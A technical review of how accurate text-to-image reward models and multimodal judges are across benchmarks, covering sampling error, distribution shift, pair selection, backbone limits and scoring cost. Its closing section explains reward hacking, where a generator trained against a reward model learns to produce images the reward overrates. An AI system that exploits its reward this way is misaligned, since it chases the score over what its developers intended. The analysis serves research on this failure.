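ImageReward's accuracy ranges from 58% to 75% depending on which question annotators were asked, even with the same prompts, images and annotators. CLIP was not trained on preferences, but when the question is how well an image matches its prompt, it is more accurate than all three reward models that give a single overall score and nearly as accurate as MPS, which takes the criterion as an input. The aesthetics predictor does equally well on aesthetics. A reward model that combines several qualities into one score can therefore be less accurate on one of them than a simple tool built for that quality, and someone who only needs to know whether an image matches its prompt may not need preference data.

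Zhang and colleagues' figures for HPSv2 may be wrong. Their accuracies for HPS and HPSv2 match to within 0.01 points on all four criteria, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. If one model's row is a copy of the other's, HPSv2's drop in accuracy from 83.3% on HPDv2 to 65.5% on MHP may not be real.

### Scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 all do worse on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts and newer generators, than on any test set in the first table. Hu and colleagues used its 1,000 text-to-image pairs to test trained reward models, a wide range of multimodal judges, and two automatic metrics that use no preference votes, CLIPScore and VQAScore. CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether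 the image shows what the prompt describes.

| Evaluator | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | judge | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | judge | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | judge | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | judge | 60.3 |
| HPSv3 | reward model | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | judge | 60.0 |
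| UnifiedReward | reward model | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | judge | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | judge | 59.1 |
| PickScore | reward model | 58.6 |
| VQAScore | metric | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | judge | 58.3 |
| Llama 4 17B | judge | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | judge | 56.0 |
| HPSv2 | reward model | 54.7 |
| ImageReward | reward model | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | judge | 51.7 |
| CLIPScore | metric | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | judge | 50.4 |

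Hu and colleagues showed each pair to the judges in both orders and averaged the results. Reward models that score each image separately don't need this step, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that their ordinary accuracy can be compared with a judge's two-order average.

With 1,000 independent pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 3.1 points. CLIPScore, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while ImageReward and HPSv2 are probably slightly better than chance. Ban and colleagues count 791 public prompts in this part of the benchmark, so some pairs may share a prompt, which could make the margin slightly wider. If 209 prompts supplied two pairs each and a model always got both right or both wrong, the margin would be 3.7 points.

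The next table probably overstates the margins because it treats two evaluators' results as independent samples, although Hu and colleagues ran both on the same pairs.

| Comparison | Gap | Margin if independent | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 over PickScore | 1.6 points | 4.3 | no |
| PickScore over HPSv2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | unclear |
| HPSv3 over HPSv2 | 5.5 | 4.3 | yes |
| Qwen3-VL-32B over HPSv3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | unclear |
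| GPT-5 over HPSv3 | 10.3 | 4.1 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | unclear |

Comparing two models' results on the same image pairs could settle the unclear cases. For example, PickScore's lead over HPSv2 would exceed sampling error if exactly one of them was right on fewer than about 40% of the pairs. This seems likely because they have the same backbone.

HPSv3's lead over PickScore shrinks from 11.3 points on HPDv3 to 1.6 here, although HPSv3 is two years newer and has a much larger backbone. The four test sets in its own paper could not have revealed this, because HPSv3 was trained on data from all four datasets. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a more extreme case in a benchmark for judging written answers about images. On 326 pairs that overlapped with a training set, models trained on that set scored 80%, against 60% to 64% for models not trained on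 it. On the other 921 pairs, the lead disappeared. Nothing indicates that HPSv3 was trained on test pairs, but a lead measured only on datasets used in training can shrink in the same way on other data.

Accuracy also varies by the kind of pair. Gemini 3 Pro gets 79.7% when the images come from different generators and 70.4% when they come from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures are 71.0% and 59.1%. The lower figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, where all the candidates come from one generator. Accuracy varies by prompt source too, and for 12 of the 16 judges it is lowest on prompts from WISE, which call for world knowledge. GPT-5 gets 66.2% on those and 78.5% on prompts from RealUnify, but these figures are based on only 111 and 93 pairs, so each has a margin of error of more than eight points.

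### Does preference training help?

Hu and colleagues found that reward models outperform untrained evaluators with the same backbone, so preference training helps. But a stronger model with no preference training for this task does even better when prompted to judge.

To measure the benefit of preference training, Hu and colleagues compare UnifiedReward (59.8%) with the Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge (50.4%), a gain of 9.4 points. They also compare three models with CLIPScore (51.0%): ImageReward gains 3.0 points, HPSv2 3.7 and PickScore 7.6. Not all of these comparisons use the same backbone. ImageReward uses BLIP, and CLIPScore originally used a smaller CLIP than PickScore does. If Hu and colleagues used the original CLIPScore, backbone size may explain some of PickScore's gain.

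VQAScore is a bigger problem for this comparison. With a Qwen2.5-VL backbone and no training on preference votes, it gets 58.3%, 7.9 points more than the Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge. Asking about one image at a time and using a probability as the score therefore recovers most of the gain that Hu and colleagues credit to preference training. Part of the reason may be position bias, which pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50% when it is averaged over both image orders. UnifiedReward and HPSv3 beat VQAScore by 1.5 and 1.9 points, which is well within sampling error.

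The stronger judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all beat every reward model in the table by at least ten points. This is despite GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being on the panel used to remove easy pairs, which probably lowered those two judges' scores. The advantage disappears with small judges. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 59.4%, level with UnifiedReward and HPSv3, which have about 7 billion parameters each. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on older images have trouble with newer ones. But the best judges are also probably much larger and come from later generations of models, so the results can't separate these causes.

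In a newer comparison, Kan and colleagues tested a version of UnifiedReward built on Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 vision-language model, against the same backbone without preference training. The preference-trained version scored 57.9% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, while the original backbone scored 66.3%. The gap of 8.4 points is about twice the margin of error. Preference training seems to have made this backbone's judgements less accurate.

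A less drastic possibility is that the loss comes mostly from skipping the reasoning. Kan and colleagues asked the untrained backbone to reason before choosing, which UnifiedReward doesn't do. UnifiedReward-Think, a version trained to write out its reasoning, scores 65.5%, nearly the same as the untrained backbone. Even with reasoning, then, training on preference votes brought no visible gain on this test.

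### Newer judges and a test that reverses the order

Kan and colleagues also report results for several judges released in 2026, and on a second test, GenAI-Bench, from 2024. All the reward models in the table have published weights, and Qwen3.5-397B is the largest open judge tested.

| Accuracy (%) | Kind | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | judge | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
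| Qwen3.5-397B | judge | 72.7 | 66.2 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | judge | 70.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | judge | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | judge | 66.3 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| HPSv3 | reward model | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| PickScore | reward model | 57.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| HPSv2 | reward model | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 2026 judges do about as well as the best ones from 2025. Open models show the clearest progress, with the top score rising from 64.1% to 72.7%. GPT-5.4 scores three points below GPT-5, but this doesn't show that it is a worse judge, because the gap is within sampling error and the two research teams used different instructions. Instructions can matter a lot, since Qwen3-VL-235B scores 62.0% in Hu and colleagues' evaluation on this benchmark and 66.6% in Kan and colleagues'.

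The figure Kan and colleagues give for Gemini 3.1 Pro may belong to an older model. Hu and colleagues report the same figure for Gemini 3 Pro, and the same score on the image-editing part of the benchmark (74.9%), so Kan and colleagues may have copied both. They must have got the GenAI-Bench results separately, because Hu and colleagues didn't use that test.

The order reverses on GenAI-Bench, where HPSv3 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 5.1. PickScore and HPSv2, both from 2023, also beat these two judges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge in the table that does better than the reward models. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 pairs before ties are removed. Even if only 1,000 remained, both of HPSv3's leads would exceed the margin of error, which would be about 4.1 points. The order is the same on the version with verified labels, so wrong labels don't explain the reversal.

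Judges do not always beat reward models outside the training distribution. They win on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has recent images and demanding prompts, but most of them don't on GenAI-Bench, which is also a cross-dataset test for PickScore and HPSv2. GenAI-Bench dates from 2024, and its images are closer to those the reward models were trained on. The panel filter can't explain the difference, because it makes Multimodal RewardBench 2 harder for judges.

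Reward models also have an advantage on data similar to what they were trained on. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompted judges can be up to 10% worse than trained reward models on the Pick-a-Pic and HPDv3 datasets. In its tests, Qwen3-VL-32B gets 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 62.6% on HPDv3, close to its 64.1% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. In Ma and colleagues' tests, HPSv3 gets 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 76.9% on HPDv3. Its accuracy drops to 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

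Some newer trained reward models are also accurate on unfamiliar pairs. UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its criteria to the prompt, reaches 69.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and RubricRM, from Kan and colleagues, reaches 72.0%. Both compare images in writing, so they share many of the drawbacks of a prompted judge.

### What it costs to score many images

The best argument for a reward model like PickScore or HPSv3 is that it can score many images. It processes each image once and outputs a number, so the developer can sort any set of images by score. A judge model usually compares two images at a time and may need to see them in both orders. It also often writes several sentences before answering, and each token requires another step of computation.

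| Task | Images a reward model scores | Comparisons by a judge | With both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 8 images | 8 | 7, in a knockout | 14 |
| Keep the best of 64 images | 64 | 63, in a knockout | 126 |
| Compare every pair among 64 images | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |
| Compare 11 generators on 12,000 prompts | 132,000 | 660,000 | 1,320,000 |

The last row gives the size of the benchmark that Ma and colleagues used to rank generators with HPSv3. A judge could make fewer comparisons by sampling prompts or by scoring one image at a time, as VQAScore does, but each call to a large judge would still usually take more compute than a pass through CLIP.

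Training a generator makes the difference even larger. Suppose training requires scores for 500,000 images, and that on one processor a reward model takes 0.05 seconds per image and a judge takes two seconds. The reward model would finish in about seven hours, and the judge would need more than eleven days. Both speeds are invented, but a 40-fold difference is plausible when one network outputs a number and a larger one writes a paragraph. Outsiders also can't get gradients from a commercial judge, so they can't use it in training methods that pass the gradient of the score back into the generator.

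Reward models that often misjudge single pairs can still be accurate enough to rank generators. Ma and colleagues report a Spearman correlation with human rankings of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. HPSv2 agrees with the human preference on only 65.3% of single HPDv3 pairs, but averaging its scores removes much of the random error. However, the aesthetics predictor reaches 0.76 without using the prompts, which suggests that placing good generators above poor ones is a fairly easy task. HPSv2 gave the same score to three of the better generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, so it couldn't help someone choose between them.

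A judge is worth its cost when there are few images, the prompts are demanding, and choosing the wrong image matters. Hu and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight images in knockout tournaments. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a benchmark of difficult prompts (also called GenAI-Bench, but different from the one Kan and colleagues used). Judges with higher accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 generally picked better images, with a correlation above 0.8. The experiment tested only judges, so it doesn't show how much worse a cheap reward model would have done.

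Hu and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over nine answers from the same judge raised accuracy by only about one percentage point for GPT and Gemini models, and not at all for Qwen3-VL, averaged over the benchmark's four tasks. Smaller judges look more promising. *MJ1* (2026) claims the best results on Multimodal RewardBench 2 for a trained judge that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. The two kinds of evaluator can also be combined. For example, HPSv3 could narrow 64 images to eight, and a judge could choose among those. This needs at most 14 judge calls instead of 126, but the judge can't choose a good image that HPSv3 has discarded.

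### Why accuracies from different tests don't share a scale

PickScore's weights haven't changed since 2023, but its accuracy ranges from under 58% to nearly 80% depending on the test.

| Test | PickScore's accuracy (%) | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 79.8 | the two images always come from different sources |
| GenAI-Bench-Verified | 79.2 | only pairs on which three experts confirmed the label |
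| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5 | familiar data, and half points for ties |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.0 | no ties, but some wrong labels |
| MHP | 69.5 | some pairs come from one generator |
| HPDv3 | 65.6 | newer generators and good photographs |
| ImageReward | 61.6 to 62.9 | only Stable Diffusion images, with low human agreement |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 57.6 to 58.6 | a panel of judges removed the easy pairs |

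The chance baseline is 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic, because of the half points for ties, and 50% on GenAI-Bench. PickScore's 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic is therefore 13.7 points above the baseline, while its 70.0% on GenAI-Bench is 20 points above.

One way to adjust for human disagreement is to measure how much of the distance between chance and the noise ceiling a model covers. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the ceiling is above 95%, PickScore covers less than a fifth of that distance. On the ImageReward test set, the ceiling could be from 65.3% to 77.7%, so PickScore's accuracy of 62.9% covers between 47% and 84%. On HPDv2, it covers at least 79% if the labels are single votes. PickScore's drop on newer images looks much worse after this adjustment than in the raw figures. But the adjustment corrects only for human disagreement, and PickScore's low result on Multimodal RewardBench 2 also reflects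 the benchmark's lack of easy pairs.

Differences between two models on the same pairs are safer to interpret, because the labels and filters are the same for both, but they apply only to the test on which they were measured. HPSv3 is 6.7 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench and 7.3 points behind it on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so anyone choosing between them needs to know which test has prompts and images more like their own.

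## Why does accuracy fall on newer images?

PickScore picks the image people prefer 79.8% of the time on HPDv2, 65.6% on HPDv3 and 58.6% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. It was not trained on any of these datasets, so it has no in-distribution advantage on the first, yet its accuracy still falls by 21.2 points. Each test uses newer images than the one before. Hu and colleagues call newer images "one plausible explanation" for the weak results of reward models on their benchmark, since several of those models were trained on images from the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era.

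Comparing accuracy on HPDv2 and Multimodal RewardBench 2 can't isolate the effect of newer images, because the prompts, the mix of pairs, the filtering, the voters and the voters' instructions also changed. Each possible cause has a different consequence that researchers could look for.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Old training images | newer training images raise accuracy on new generators, with everything else equal |
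| Demanding prompts | accuracy falls on difficult prompts even with old generators |
| Close pairs | accuracy is lower when one generator made both images |
| Removal of easy pairs | accuracy recovers on an unfiltered sample |
| Voters and instructions | accuracy changes when people answer a different question about the same images |
| Backbone | accuracy stays low even after training on new images |

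### Old training images

Something other than the age of the training images must also affect accuracy. HPSv3 has newer training images than PickScore, a much larger backbone and more than twice as many preference pairs, yet it leads by only 1.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which is within sampling error. HPSv2 has the same backbone as PickScore and comes from the same year, but it trails PickScore by 3.9 points.

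HPSv3's training data are only partly new, which weakens this comparison. Ma and colleagues list 1,088,274 images in HPDv3. About 221,000 of them, or a fifth, came from the five most recent generators with a large share (FLUX.1-dev, Kolors, HunyuanDiT, Stable Diffusion 3 and Infinity). Another 328,000 came from HPDv2, and many of the others are new images from old generators such as GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nearly half of HPSv3's training pairs come from HPDv2, Pick-a-Pic and the ImageReward dataset. Even the newest generators in the training data are older than the benchmark's GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4, so both reward models may be out of date for images from those two.

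Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3's backbone on one older dataset at a time. On HPDv3, these models scored 66.6% (HPDv2), 64.9% (Pick-a-Pic) and 63.4% (ImageReward), compared with 76.9% for the full mixture. The backbone was the same, so the difference of at least ten points came from the data. The gain could have come from any of three features of the full mixture: it has newer images, it has more pairs, and many of its votes came from annotators who followed the same instructions as those who labelled the test set.

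### Pairs from one generator and pairs from two

HPDv2 has no same-model pairs, but they make up 57.4% of Multimodal RewardBench 2. All five judges in the text-to-image breakdown by Hu and colleagues do worse on them. A judge's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracies on the two kinds of pair, weighted by the share $s$ of same-model pairs:

$$a = s \cdot a_{\text{same}} + (1-s) \cdot a_{\text{different}}$$

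For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 0.574 × 70.4 + 0.426 × 79.7 = 74.4%, which is its reported score. Changing $s$ gives the scores the same judges would get on other mixtures of the same kinds of pairs. The 57.4% row has the reported scores.

| Same-model pairs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.7 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| 20% | 77.8 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
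| 57.4% | 74.4 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| 100% | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 59.1 |

Changing only the mix of same-model and different-model pairs can move Gemini 3 Pro's score by up to 9.3 points, with a margin of error of about five points. The mix can also change how judges rank. GPT-5 is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on different-model pairs but worse on same-model pairs, and they tie at 70.5% only because the benchmark's mix is close to the one at which their scores are equal.

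Hu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for reward models, but we can estimate how much of PickScore's drop the share of same-model pairs could explain. If PickScore's accuracy falls as much on same-model pairs as Gemini 3 Pro's or Qwen3-VL-32B's does, going from no such pairs to 57.4% would lower its overall accuracy by five to seven points. In the more extreme case where PickScore is only 50% accurate on same-model pairs, the same as chance, its accuracy on different-model pairs would have to be (58.6 − 0.574 × 50) / 0.426, or 70.2%, which is still 9.6 points below its score on HPDv2. The share of same-model pairs therefore explains at most 11.6 of the 21.2 points, unless PickScore does worse than chance on them.

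People usually agree on which of two images from one generator is better, so similarity alone probably doesn't explain the models' lower accuracy. They agreed on 95.3% of the benchmark's text-to-image pairs, and even if all of the disagreement were on same-model pairs, they would still have agreed on about 92% of those. Filtering inflates these figures, but probably not enough to explain the gap to Gemini 3 Pro's 70.4%. The images probably share a style and differ in details, such as a missing object or a misspelled word, that people notice and models miss.

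Different-model pairs have also become closer. On the benchmark, GPT-Image-1 wins 60.4% of its comparisons, Imagen 4 wins 57.4%, Imagen 4 Ultra 56.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 54.3%, so recognising which generator made an image helps little in choosing between these four. The older shortcut of preferring the better generator's style still works against FLUX, which wins 36.8%. These rates may understate the differences, because the filter removed the most one-sided pairs and any same-model pairs in the count would pull every generator's win rate towards 50%.

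HPDv3 helps separate the effect of pair selection from the other causes. PickScore's accuracy is 14.2 points lower on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. Same-model pairs and filtering by a panel of judges can't explain this drop, because HPDv3's pairs compare different generators (or a generator with a photograph) and no panel removed the easy ones. These two factors may well explain some of the further drop on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

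### Demanding prompts

Difficult prompts can make a pair harder or easier to judge. A prompt with twelve requirements takes longer to check, but it also gives one of the generators more chances to fail visibly. Averaging over the 16 judges that Hu and colleagues tested gives these accuracies for each source of prompts:

| Prompt source | Pairs | Average accuracy of 16 judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 111 | 57.4 |
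| EvalMuse | 390 | 59.7 |
| R2I-Bench | 128 | 60.1 |
| OneIG-Bench | 278 | 64.3 |
| RealUnify | 93 | 66.6 |

Judges are least accurate on pairs from the WISE prompts, as expected if demanding prompts lower accuracy. But pairs from R2I-Bench, which was designed around reasoning, are no harder than those from EvalMuse, a more general benchmark. Averaging over judges doesn't remove much of the sampling error in the smaller sources, because all 16 judged the same pairs. The source of the prompts could clearly change accuracy by several points, but a prompt that is hard for the generator isn't necessarily hard for the judge.

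Long prompts are a separate problem for reward models built on CLIP. CLIP's text network takes at most 77 tokens, or roughly 50 to 60 words, so PickScore scores an image without using most of a 430-word Arena prompt. This truncation should lower PickScore's accuracy much more than that of HPSv3, whose backbone accepts far longer text. The two models are about equally accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so truncation is unlikely to be the main problem there, though it could be on Arena-T2I Hard.

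### Detail that the prompt didn't ask for

Newer generators add more texture, lighting and background than older ones did. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give such images too low a score. These backbones learned to match images with text, so visual content that the text doesn't mention reduces the match. Ba and colleagues divide the information in an image into a part $S$ that it shares with the prompt and a part $E$ that is extra. If $T$ is the information in the prompt, their approximation of the CLIP score is

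$$\text{score} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{T\,(S+E)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image contains 3 of them and adds 1 of its own, so it scores $3/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.75$. A richer image contains 3.5 of them and adds 5.5, so it scores lower, at $3.5/\sqrt{4 \times 9} \approx 0.58$, even though it covers more of the prompt. Ba and colleagues don't derive the formula from how CLIP works, so it is better treated as an intuition than a proof.

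To test the idea, Ba and colleagues took 800 prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO and had language models add detail to each one. Six generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev, made images from both versions. The images from the more detailed prompts got lower average scores from CLIP, BLIP and all the human preference models tested. Ba and colleagues also report scores for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which show the size of the effect. The last column converts the gap between the two averages into a Bradley–Terry probability, assuming a temperature of 100 for CLIP and HPSv2.

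| Scoring model | Original prompt | Refined prompt | Predicted preference for the plainer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 52% |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 | 51% |

CLIP has a strong bias towards the plainer image, but the three reward models are nearly neutral on average. Preference training seems to have removed most of that bias. Being neutral would still be a fault if people clearly prefer the richer images, but Ba and colleagues didn't collect votes on these pairs.

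Ba and colleagues also built a large dataset, Pick-High, from 360,000 fairly short Pick-a-Pic prompts. A small language model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each prompt, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated an image from the expanded prompt. They then grouped this image with the preferred and rejected images from Pick-a-Pic and assumed that it ranked above both. Experts checked 1,000 items and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but this does not show that the experts preferred them.

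| Accuracy (%) | Preferred over rejected image, by real votes | New image over preferred image, by assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT-HP (Ba et al.) | 66.4 | 100 |

PickScore rates the newer, more detailed image higher three times out of four, about as often as it agrees with real votes on the older pairs. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to underrate detail, although the better quality of the newer images may outweigh a penalty for extra content. ImageReward's results are more consistent with such a tendency. ICT-HP, the model Ba and colleagues propose, combines a score for how fully the image contains the prompt with one for visual quality. Its accuracy is perfect on the constructed pairs but 8.4 points lower than PickScore's on real votes. It may have learned to recognise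 the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which generated every winning image in the constructed pairs.

The theory also implies that the penalty should be largest for short prompts, which leave most of the picture unmentioned. This effect may help explain why CLIP scores below 50% on HPDv3, but it is less likely to explain low scores on benchmarks whose long prompts describe many of the details.

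### What voters look for, and what models look for

Accuracy can fall when annotators are asked a different question, even if the images stay the same. On MHP, ImageReward's accuracy varied by 17 points depending on which criterion annotators were judging.

The voting procedures behind HPDv3 and Multimodal RewardBench 2 were very different. Ma and colleagues report timings for two example pairs from HPDv3, on which annotators took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest answer took less than a second. The HPDv3 instructions emphasised fine detail and aesthetics. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues paid annotators $85 an hour and had them rate each image's faithfulness to the prompt before choosing. An attractive image that lacks an object named in the prompt is more likely to win under HPDv3's procedure. HPSv3 was trained on many votes cast under that procedure and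 PickScore wasn't, which could be one reason HPSv3's lead over PickScore is much smaller on Multimodal RewardBench 2 than on HPDv3.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) examined which qualities go with a high overall rating. They generated images from PartiPrompts prompts with 14 open generators, and more than 40 AI researchers compared about 30 pairs each. For each pair, one person chose the better image overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition (the number and position of objects), style, and whether the requested objects were present. The team then asked multimodal judges the same questions.

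People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated strongly with that attribute too. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes correlated very weakly with one another. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that people and model judges can reach similar overall verdicts in different ways.

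Part of this difference may come from the procedure. People answered all the questions on one form, so someone who liked an image could easily have given it higher scores on every question. The judges rated one attribute per prompt, which would weaken the correlations between their answers. The raters were also an unusual group, although a comparison with college students on some of the data gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.88.

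On the overall question, PickScore's correlation with the human ratings was 0.498, ahead of GPT-4o (0.461), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.407), and HPSv2 and ImageReward (both 0.398). On Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-4o is slightly ahead of PickScore (60.3% to 58.6%). Both gaps are small, but the order could have reversed because the annotators there cared more about missing objects than these researchers did. PickScore may also have trouble with newer images. The generators in this study range from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and many are variants of Stable Diffusion XL. PickScore's training data include images from that family.

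### Limits of the backbone

A backbone that can't detect a fault in an image will produce wrong scores however good the votes are. Parthasarathy and colleagues ran simple tests for this weakness. In one, they rendered a 3D human body in normal and impossible poses and asked whether the anatomy was correct. In another, they asked whether one object was above, below, left or right of another.

| Accuracy (%) | Anatomy | Position |
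|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 75.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA, before training on these tasks | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA, best result after training | 57.6 | 91.2 |

Training nearly solved the position test, so the problem there was mostly a lack of suitable examples. Training hardly helped with anatomy, where the judges often classified valid but energetic poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that vision networks trained on captions learn which objects are in a picture but not how bodies bend. The tests used plain renderings and judges from 2024, so the figures don't carry over directly to current models. But if better generators make fewer gross errors, more comparisons will depend on subtle faults like these.

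The experiments by Ma and colleagues vary the backbone and the training data almost independently. The top-left figure is for HPSv2, an earlier model with different training settings.

| Accuracy on HPDv3 (%) | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on HPSv3's full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.6 | 76.9 |

Changing only the backbone adds 1.3 points and changing only the data takes away 1.8, but changing both adds 11.6. Most of the gain requires both changes, so there is no single way to divide it between the backbone and the data. Model size also seems to matter, because Qwen2-VL-2B reached only 66.3% with the full mixture.

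On the older tests, the larger backbone makes little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on Pick-a-Pic scores 70.6% on that dataset's test set, while PickScore, which uses CLIP-H, scores 70.5%. On the ImageReward test set, Qwen2-VL-7B scores 65.5% and ImageReward scores 65.1%. Human disagreement may leave both backbones little room to improve on those pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B does have an advantage on HPDv3, where people agree more often, but HPDv3 is also in-distribution for any model trained on the full mixture. Running the same four models on Multimodal RewardBench 2 would show whether the advantage holds on out-of-distribution pairs.

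### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled test would cross old and new generators with old and new prompts, and have the same voters judge all the pairs under the same instructions. It could use 1,000 short prompts like those in HPDv2 and 1,000 long ones from recent users. Two old generators (say, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion XL) and two new ones (GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image) would generate images for every prompt. Each prompt would have one same-model pair and one different-model pair from the old generators, and one of each from the new generators. This gives 2,000 pairs for each of the four combinations of old or new generators and prompts, all with the same mix of pair types.

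Voters would see pairs from all four combinations in random order, with the option of calling a tie. Nobody would filter the pairs beforehand. Suppose a reward model then had these accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | Old generators | New generators |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 74 | 68 |
| New prompts | 70 | 60 |

Accuracy falls by 14 points from the top-left cell to the bottom-right cell, where both the generators and the prompts are new. New generators alone lower accuracy by six points, and new prompts alone lower it by four. The other four points are lost only when both change, which could happen, for example, because the reward model can't check long prompts against crowded images. With 2,000 pairs in each cell, the margin of error on this extra drop would be about four points, so the test could only just detect it. With 300 pairs per cell, the margin would be more than ten points.

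Collecting five votes on each pair, 40,000 in total, would show how often people agree in each cell. If they agreed less on new generators, part of the six-point drop would come from closer pairs rather than unfamiliar images. To measure the effect of the instructions, researchers could take a shared subset of pairs and have a random half of the voters judge them by appearance first and the other half by faithfulness to the prompt.

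A drop on new generators still wouldn't prove that old training images caused it, because new images might be harder for any reward model. Testing the cause requires training the same backbone twice, once on votes about old images and once on an equal number of votes about new ones, with the same prompts and voters. If old training images are the problem, the version trained on new images should do better on the new generators and gain little or nothing on the old ones. Repeating this with a second backbone would show whether the benefit of newer images depends on the backbone, as the HPDv3 results suggest. These experiments would be the expensive part, since each version needs many thousands of training votes.

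The test could start from the images that Ba and colleagues already have from old and new generators for 800 prompts, in both plain and refined versions. Researchers would mainly need to add a second image from each generator, to make same-model pairs, and collect human votes, which Ba and colleagues' experiment lacked.

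## What happens when an image generator is trained against the reward?

In an ordinary test, the reward model scores a set of images chosen in advance. When a generator is trained against the reward model, the scores influence which images the generator makes next. If the reward model scores some kind of image too high, the generator makes more of it, and the images become less and less like those the reward model was trained on.

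Many papers call the result reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as exploiting weaknesses in the reward to get high scores while doing poorly on the real goal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for over-optimisation.

### How training changes the images

Ban and colleagues used a typical training loop in the study that introduced Arena's reward model. Each of the 150 steps in a run starts with 48 prompts. FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, makes 24 images for each prompt, and the reward model scores all 1,152. An update then makes images that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. The updated generator makes the images for the next step.

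Small errors in the reward model compound when a generator is trained against it. Suppose the reward model overrates images with unrequested lettering, which the original generator adds to one image in 1,000. If each update raises the odds of lettering by 5%, the odds after 150 updates are about 1,500 times higher, and 60% of images have lettering. A test of 1,000 pairs from the original generator would contain about two such images, so the reward model could misjudge both without visibly affecting its accuracy.

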